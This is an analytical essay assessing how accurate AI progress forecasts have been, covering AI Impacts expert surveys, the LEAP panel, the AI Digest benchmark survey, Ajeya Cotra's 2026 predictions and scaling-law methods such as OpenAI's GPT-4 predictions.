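AI Impacts asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of the event happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both questions.

The two halves gave very different answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out the median responses on high-level machine intelligence from 2023:

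| Wording | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |

The 50% date is about 2043 with one wording and 2063 with the other. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the 20-year gap can't come from a difference between the two groups of respondents.

The gap is even larger between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labour. Because occupations are made up of tasks, this should happen no later than machines being able to do every task. But in 2023 the published 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the fourth survey can't fully explain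 the gap, though the different definitions may contribute.

The year 2047 is when the average of the researchers' probabilities reached 50%, not their median answer. To calculate it, the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the probabilities for each future year. A few confident people can shift such an average a lot. If five people put the chance for some year at 0, 0, 5, 60 and 90%, the mean is 31% and the median is 5%.

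Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, combining the questions on tasks and occupations and using medians instead of means. He got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is confident that giving a single year hides too much. In his analysis, the middle half of experts' estimates for the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

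The prediction being tested depends partly on which wording of the question the tester picks. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to write a top-forty hit gave a median of ten years, while those asked how likely AI was to be able to do so within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. If AI could do it by 2026, the first forecast was about right and the second was too low.

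### Milestones that have come due

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* checks the first survey's forecasts for narrow tasks against which tasks had become feasible five and a half years after the survey. It counts a task as feasible if a laboratory had done it and disclosed it within one further year, by about February 2023.

The researchers' forecasts implied that nine tasks would be feasible by then, and the author judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times closer. So the researchers showed no clear bias towards expecting too much or too little progress. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

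A score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 you would get by answering 50% to everything. One reader thought the researchers had hardly beaten chance. The author replied that respondents had to use probabilities of 10, 50 and 90%, and that picking among those at random would score about 0.36.

Whether the researchers did well also depends on rulings that people dispute:

| Task | First plausible system | Author's ruling | Dispute |
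|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a bilingual person unskilled in translation | ChatGPT | No | One reader's quick tests favoured ChatGPT, but bilingual friends of the author thought they were still better |
| Write a high-school essay that earns high marks | ChatGPT, or Microsoft's Bing chatbot | No | A teacher gave two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | OpenAI's Whisper | Yes | Readers disagreed about its performance in noise |
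| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | DeepMind's AlphaStar | No | It could beat 99.8% of players, but not the champions |
| Write Python code for sorting, given a specification and examples | OpenAI's Codex | Yes | It had seen sorting code in its training data |
| Explain its play in a computer game | ChatGPT | Yes | The author first ruled no, then had ChatGPT explain its moves in Scrabble |
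| Beat people at Angry Birds | None | No | Laboratories may never have seriously tried |

According to Grace and colleagues, the 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of translation by 2024 and of the school essay by 2026. If ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot count, translation came one or two years early and the essay about three years early. Under the stricter rulings, neither had happened by February 2023, which is consistent with both forecasts.

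The score is sensitive to individual rulings, since with 32 tasks on the list, one ruling can move the average by up to 0.03. On the essay task, the author accepted that it would be reasonable to count Bing's chatbot, which came out after the deadline but which Microsoft and OpenAI must have built earlier. Counting it would bring the number of tasks achieved to eleven and the researchers' score to 0.24, almost the same as answering 50% to everything.

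Part of the StarCraft dispute is about what the question left out. AlphaStar played under limits on how fast it could act, because winning by clicking faster isn't interesting. One reader argued that it could probably have beaten the champions without those limits, and that someone could have trained it to read the screen. Another pointed to a lack of progress since 2019. The author first counted the milestone as met, then changed the ruling because the best version had beaten the champion Serral only when he played under heavy restrictions.

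Angry Birds is harder to score because the survey told respondents to predict what would be feasible, regardless of whether a laboratory would choose to do it. The researchers gave Angry Birds a 90% chance of being feasible by the scoring date. Perhaps they were right and no one with the means cared to demonstrate it. Scorers can check only public demonstrations without guessing, but if they require one, they will count some correct forecasts as wrong. The author thought it 40–50% likely that laboratories could have managed two of four unmet tasks (Angry Birds, a set of Atari games, folding laundry and learning Go from few games) if they had tried a year earlier.

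The second survey gives a stronger reason to doubt the researchers' skill. A reader working on a similar scoring project noticed that the 2022 respondents still placed several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT could do a few months later. At least one task had clearly been done before the survey went out. The author agreed that respondents seemed poorly informed about recent work, although some medians had moved in the right direction. The median for answering open-ended questions, for example, fell from about ten years away in 2016 to about three in 2022. If researchers don't know what AI can already do, they may have got their 2016 forecasts roughly right by luck.

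Other dates from the surveys are close. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that AI could drive a truck by 2027. Those surveyed in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI could do each of two software tasks by 2028, building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model (adjusting one with further training). Judging the software forecasts will require deciding how much a person may specify, correct or set up for the machine. The dates for writing a bestseller (2049) and working as a surgeon (2053) are too far off to test.

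### The moving date for human-level machines

Newspapers quote the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence more than any other forecast. Portfolio lists this date for all four surveys. The occupation dates have not always moved to earlier years.

| Survey | Answers analysed | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
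| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The two dates for 2022 are those that Portfolio and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* give.)

AI researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to researchers revising their forecasts, nearly all after the summer of 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third surveys, so the obvious explanation is that they surprised researchers.

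That reading is probably right, but the forecast can't be scored yet because there is no outcome to compare it with. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2060, the 2016 respondents will have been nearly exact, and the 2024 respondents, who had seen far more evidence, will have been 18 years too early. The low end of the distribution doesn't help much either. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027, so they thought it nine times more likely that 2027 would pass without them.

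A moving date can show that earlier beliefs were unstable. Forecasters who use evidence well will change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. If they expect to move their date earlier next year, they should move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people keep reacting too little to what they see. Three revisions are too few to be a long run, and one of them was only a year or two. The occupation date also moved nearly thirty years later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved earlier.

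The surveys also polled different people each time, so the date could have moved without anyone changing their mind. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2022), reports on a separate late-2019 survey that avoided this problem by asking some of the 2016 respondents again. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts cautions that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, including the definition, so its dates don't belong in the same series.

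### Who doesn't answer

About 15% of the people invited in 2023 replied, and about 10% in 2024. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The objection mainly concerns the questions about the risk of human extinction, but it also applies to the predicted dates if people who expect rapid progress are more likely to reply.

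AI Impacts can answer concerns about response bias fairly well for the risk questions. Its invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, and people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. There is less evidence about bias in the dates. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did, so a sample that represented them fully would have given a slightly earlier date.

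Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably missing from the surveys too. Portfolio reports that they publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. They know of results that nobody outside has seen, so their absence could make the forecasts too cautious. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Correcting for both effects would require knowing how large each one is. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

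### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tried to fix several of these problems with a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, LEAP, which began in June 2025 and will collect forecasts from its members every month until 2028. The institute chose members for their standing in their fields, including more than 330 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also answer for comparison. Most questions have a fixed date and a stated source for the answer, so the institute can build a record of the same people's forecasts over time.

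The panel gives some evidence about the missing company researchers, since 20 of its 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. The industry group therefore did not expect much faster progress than the rest, though 20 people are too few to show much about the leading companies.

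Although LEAP's questions were careful, the institute misreported one result. LEAP asked members what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability, since a person can be certain that 23% of a panel will pick one scenario and that most will pick something else.

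Few of the LEAP panel's questions have reached their deadlines, but some results are already close to the forecasts or beyond them. One example is the result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems at the first attempt and none of the hard ones. The median LEAP expert expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares that forecast with the 33% that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored on one set of problems. The institute takes recent benchmark results as a sign that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

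If the 33% stands, the experts missed by 19 points, while a forecast of no change from zero would have missed by 33. The size of the miss may be misleading, because the benchmark's makers keep adding new problems to limit contamination, and a score on one set may not carry over to the next. A set may also be so small that a few problems change the score a lot. On a set of 15 hard problems, the difference between 13% and 33% is three problems.

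LEAP also asked what the best time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of 2026. The panel's median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The best recorded value in May was already 3 hours 6 minutes. This forecast was much closer than the programming one, but seven months remained, and a further rise of more than 24 minutes would put the result above the panel's range.

The forecasts for FrontierMath look much too low. In 2025, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. By September 2026, a model from one of OpenAI's rivals had scored around 80% on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Whether the benchmark counts as saturated will depend on how the question defines saturation, but the experts who expected it to take until after 2030 will be right only if progress stalls just short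 of that point for more than four years.

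## The 2025 survey of benchmark scores and the forecasts for 2026

Another group of forecasters predicted FrontierMath scores only a year ahead, and their median was almost exactly right. At the end of 2024, when people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled, AI Digest invited the public to predict the best scores on FrontierMath and four other benchmarks by 31 December 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

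### Who answered

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question. AI Digest advertised the survey on Twitter, through its mailing list and through its own networks, according to its report *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Some well-known researchers shared their forecasts, and their followers may then have taken part. Respondents who saw those forecasts before answering may have been swayed by them, which would make the responses less independent.

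The respondents were mostly new to the field and expected fast progress. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The wording may explain some of that gap, since AI Digest asked about all cognitive tasks and AI Impacts asked about all tasks.

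OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The published medians combine the two groups, although the second group knew much more.

### The five results

The errors below are the median forecast minus the result, so a negative error means that respondents expected too little.

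| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the respondents' root-mean-square error was 12.3 points. The no-change baseline, which is weak, had an error of 40.9 points, or 35 if it starts from the scores that OpenAI announced for o3 on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The respondents also did better than Hypermind's forecasters, whose first-year error was 19.6 points, though on a different set of benchmarks.

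Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and fewer than half did. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 usable intervals contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. The share was lowest on Cybench, at 70%, and highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. There were only five results, so the intervals aren't 684 independent tests.

The combined FrontierMath median of 40% was accurate because early and late forecasters missed in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that the median of the early forecasts was around 30 points too low and the median of the later ones around 10 points too high. People who answered before o3 therefore expected roughly 10%, a score that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024, and people who answered afterwards expected roughly 50%. If AI Digest had closed the survey on 19 December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been the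 worst of the five.

Some of the later overshoot may have come from using different organizations' tests for the starting score and the final result. The survey gave o3's score as 24%, from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's tests determined the final result, and o3's highest score on those was 18.7%. A respondent who extrapolated from 24% therefore started about five points too high.

Knowing more did not always make forecasts more accurate. The analyst who wrote up the results for Epoch AI had predicted in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and still thinks 75% was a reasonable forecast at the time. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of both would score about 75%. But a problem's level doesn't determine whether models can solve it, partly because they can sometimes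 guess an answer from an informal argument. The analyst also admits reading too much into o3's jump.

### Why respondents missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. In Epoch AI's reading, many stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, since a model that does well on a cybersecurity benchmark may look dangerous and attract scrutiny, but the companies published their scores.

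The survey also gave respondents a Cybench baseline that was too low. It listed the best score as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Binksmith and colleagues say they did not know about that result while the survey was running. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Respondents might have expected a smaller rise from a higher baseline, so the low baseline probably explains at most half of the error.

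Respondents forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high, for reasons that Epoch AI considers broadly sound. Some thought coding tasks suited the new reasoning models. Others noted that companies work hard to raise this score, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model. A third group argued that scores were on the steep part of the S-curve and would soon level off near 90%.

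That last argument was based on a starting score of about 72%, from o3's announcement. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept this score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. Software engineers fixing a real bug don't have the hidden tests that would tell them which of five attempts works. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%, so under the survey's rules the benchmark was about ten points further from its ceiling than these respondents believed.

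Other respondents made the opposite mistake. AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some had reasoned from the original 55%. Their forecasts would have pulled the median down, but it was still seven points too high.

Epoch AI can't fully explain why the best score stopped at 80.9%. It estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty, which would still allow a score of 90%, and 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models it tested. Epoch AI says the shortfall may be due to chance. Falling seven points short of the forecast on one benchmark is weak evidence that people expect too much of AI coding.

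### Results that changed after the deadline

Epoch AI's analysis first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the original OSWorld tasks, so the correction also moved the AI result from six points below the students' score to just above it.

Even the corrected figure is hard to compare with the 24.5% at the start, because OSWorld's tasks keep changing. Its maintainers altered most of them in July 2025, and about a tenth depend on live web pages, which can also change. The 48-point rise therefore reflects both better models and changed tasks, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

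The RE-Bench question asked for the best average score on the original seven tasks. The result of 1.13 is the average for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Gemini would have matched the forecast of 1.1 over all seven if it had averaged about 1.03 on the other two. Scores of 0.8 on both would have lowered the result to 1.04, and scores of 1.5 would have raised it to 1.24. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini if someone had tested them. The forecast was good, but the measurement wasn't precise enough to support an error as small as 0.03.

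The missing task on Cybench matters less. Planned Obsolescence, AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra's blog, notes that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39. On all 40 it would have scored 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether it solved the missing task, and respondents' forecasts would have been well below either figure.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and improve itself without human control. OpenAI raised both ratings. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

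OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May AI Digest expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous, but the final ruling was yes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard by giving people with basic training meaningful help. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14 without the weapons question and 0.26 with it, the latter slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Lifland, who was also a forecaster, oversaw these rulings and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous.

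### Short and long timelines

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores in the survey ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. On the five benchmarks, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

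Because the respondents were about right on benchmarks, AI Futures Project infers that the world may be roughly on track for their median date of 2030, though it calls this inference naive. But the people who expected a later date predicted the benchmarks just as well, so accuracy on benchmarks can't show which date is more likely.

Forecasters who disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive may not disagree much about benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median date was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects it to take several decades. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think the tests measure little of what matters. RE-Bench tasks, for example, are neat and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many experiments at once, so a model could reach the top of RE-Bench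 without being able to replace a research team.

People's ranks depended partly on when they answered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before o3 was announced. Cotra came third overall even though she registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the announcement.

### Revenue

The largest surprise was revenue rather than a benchmark score. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the correct figure for December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew 4.8-fold, which hardly anyone had predicted. Tripling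 the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old baseline explains only a small part of the miss.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra reviewed her 2025 forecasts in January 2026. She had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue. The same post included her forecasts for 2026. These all resolve on 31 December, so the scores so far are interim.

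Cotra's median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169. The record was then 154, held by Gemini 3 Pro, and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly continued the trend. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. At the rate Cotra assumed, the record would reach 169 about seven weeks later and end the year slightly above her median.

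AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and also covers results up to 31 December. One of its questions is about the same index. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies that question and lets people bet play money on the outcome. In March the odds implied a 62% chance of a score of 170 or more, and by April this had risen to 73%. The bettors thus expected slightly more than Cotra did. If Epoch AI rescales the index, the market's rules say that the person who resolves the question may adjust the scores or declare the outcome ambiguous.

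### The 24-hour time horizon

Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time of the forecast was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which would have brought the record to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised the figure because the most recent doublings might have been faster.

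Cotra gave up this forecast within weeks. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 100 by then would take about three doublings, or one every three and a half months.

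The estimate of 12 hours is weak evidence by itself, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 hours, barely above the previous record, to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. Cotra relied more on the individual results. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would probably take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Elsewhere, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very exact specifications, work that would take one person weeks or months.

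Cotra also gives a reason why horizons might start to rise faster than any steady doubling. A team can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but it can split most month-long projects into parts. If year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could in principle work on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand all of it might itself take two months.

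AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made a similar revision at about the same time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both cited new models, including Opus 4.6, and METR's revised measurements.

It may be impossible to score either of Cotra's forecasts. In May METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The record has therefore passed her 20th percentile of 15 hours, but METR can't say whether it has passed 24 hours. She warned in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and later that it might struggle to build them.

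Mythos also arrived during another group's survey, much as o3 had. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the record 80% horizon as 1.5 hours when the LEAP panel began answering on 20 April. METR's update of 8 May roughly doubled that record before the survey closed. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 therefore combine answers from people who knew about Mythos and people who didn't.

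The 2026 AI Digest survey asks how fast time horizons are doubling, a measure that depends less on any single model. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* describes the method. The resolver takes every model that set a record in the twelve months up to the latest record, plots the logarithm of its horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. If the record rises from 5 to 20 hours over a year at a steady exponential rate, the doubling time is six months. If it stays at 5 hours until September and then jumps to 20, the result can differ because the line is fitted to all the points.

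One trader applied the method to the seven record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got 3.7 months. In March the market's probability of a final figure below four months was 53%. Lifland again makes the final ruling. He may include models that METR tests only after the deadline, and he won't accept the best of many attempts if a grading program selects it. These rules don't fix the shortage of long tasks, which makes the data points, and therefore the line through them, unreliable.

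### The Olympiad and nine other tasks

Cotra also chose ten tasks for 2026, an easier and a harder one in each of five fields. She estimated about an 80% chance that AI could do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. The easier mathematics task was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, the AI systems with gold-medal scores had all failed on problem 6, which is typically the hardest.

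She reviewed all ten as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Several AI systems had scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July Olympiad. That settles the forecast without anyone having to decide which problem was hardest. Most of the other tasks needed more judgement:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
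| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible this year |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not done |
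| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Disputed |

The birthday party has the same problem as Angry Birds in the 2016 survey. Fable thought that an AI had probably organised such a party already without anyone documenting it, but Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but allowed that agents might manage it if someone spent more on the set-up than a child's party is worth.

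The dispute about the mathematics paper comes from the wording of her forecast, which was about writing a paper. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them, but several people told her that agents couldn't explain their results well enough. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics itself, so she considers that AI exceeded the forecast as she intended it.

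Cotra's overall impression is that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The counts mildly support this. If her probabilities were right and the tasks were completed at a steady rate, about three of the ten would have been done by mid-August. She counts three as done or probably done and one as disputed. With so few tasks, the judgment on the disputed one determines whether her forecasts look too cautious or accurate. She also warns that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

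In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Her test was whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 came out she thought it was about right. No company is likely to run this experiment, so whoever judges the forecast will have to estimate what would have happened instead of counting finished tasks.

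## Statistical models tested on past model releases

Cotra and the survey respondents combined trends with their own judgement, so nobody can rerun their forecasts from an earlier date. Researchers can do this with formulas, and have tested several by fitting them to some AI models and predicting the scores of others. These tests differ in how much the forecaster must already know. Some formulas need only a date, while others need a new model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) or even its scores on other benchmarks, which makes the task much easier.

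### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance how well the model would perform. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions, both extrapolated from much smaller models.

The first prediction was about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI measured it on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, and fitted this curve:

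L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The smaller models each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and reports that the prediction closely matched the final loss.

Loss says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. For this it used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and the following formula:

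−(average of log pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

Suppose the left-hand side is 2.4 for a model with a thousandth of the compute, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 9%. If every tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, three such increases reduce it to 0.3, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 74%.

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training ended, so this tests a forecast made in advance. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The GPT-4 Technical Report plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The paper doesn't give the error in percentage points for any of these predictions.

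The test was also limited to problems that small models could sometimes solve, because OpenAI couldn't estimate very low pass rates. It therefore shows little about abilities that appear only in large models. OpenAI acknowledges that some abilities are hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had been doing worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

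*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the HumanEval formula with a constant for errors that more compute can't remove. It also gives the model k attempts at each problem and counts a success if any attempt works. The choice of k changes how predictable the results are. Replacing compute with separate variables for model size and the amount of training text gave a closer fit within the range of the data, but that doesn't guarantee a better forecast outside it.

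People outside OpenAI had to forecast GPT-4's performance without access to OpenAI's small models. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* reviews one such forecast, which estimated GPT-4's loss and used it to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the forecast was 7 points too low. A forecast of no improvement on the previous record of 75.2% would have been 11 points too low.

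### From compute to a general score

In 2024 Owen tested whether training compute could predict benchmark scores across model families, which are groups of models that a developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. This is harder than OpenAI's task because developers use compute differently. Many train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. Owen corrected for this by converting each model's compute into the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. A direct forecast from the corrected compute had an error of about 12 points on later data.

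Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, related compute to benchmark results through a general ability score. They assumed that this score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a different line for each model family. A sigmoid, the same for every family, then converts the score into a benchmark result.

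To get the general score, Ruan and colleagues collected results for 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. This sum, called the first principal component, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. The first three components together explained about 97%, and they used all three.

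For their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. Other researchers had called several of the test tasks emergent because models seemed to go suddenly from failure to success at a certain size. With more models on the plot, the jumps became smooth S-curves. The general scores also predicted the larger models' results much more accurately than compute did.

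Ruan and colleagues then predicted how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents. They held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks, which were both models on one and only GPT-4 on the other. They describe the predictions as accurate, but they had only three results to check them against. In a stronger test, they took formulas they had published in May 2024 and applied them that September to 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up on these models too.

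However, Ruan and colleagues' method can't predict when a model will reach a given score. To predict GPT-4's score as an agent, they needed its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so GPT-4 already had to exist. Forecasting a score for a future date also requires predicting the general score.

### The two-step method

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added that missing step and compared it with simpler methods. Their one-step method goes straight from an input x, either release date or the logarithm of training compute, to a benchmark score y:

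y = σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, and a and b set its steepness and position. They fitted it only to frontier models. (With compute as the input, these are the models that no model with less compute had beaten.)

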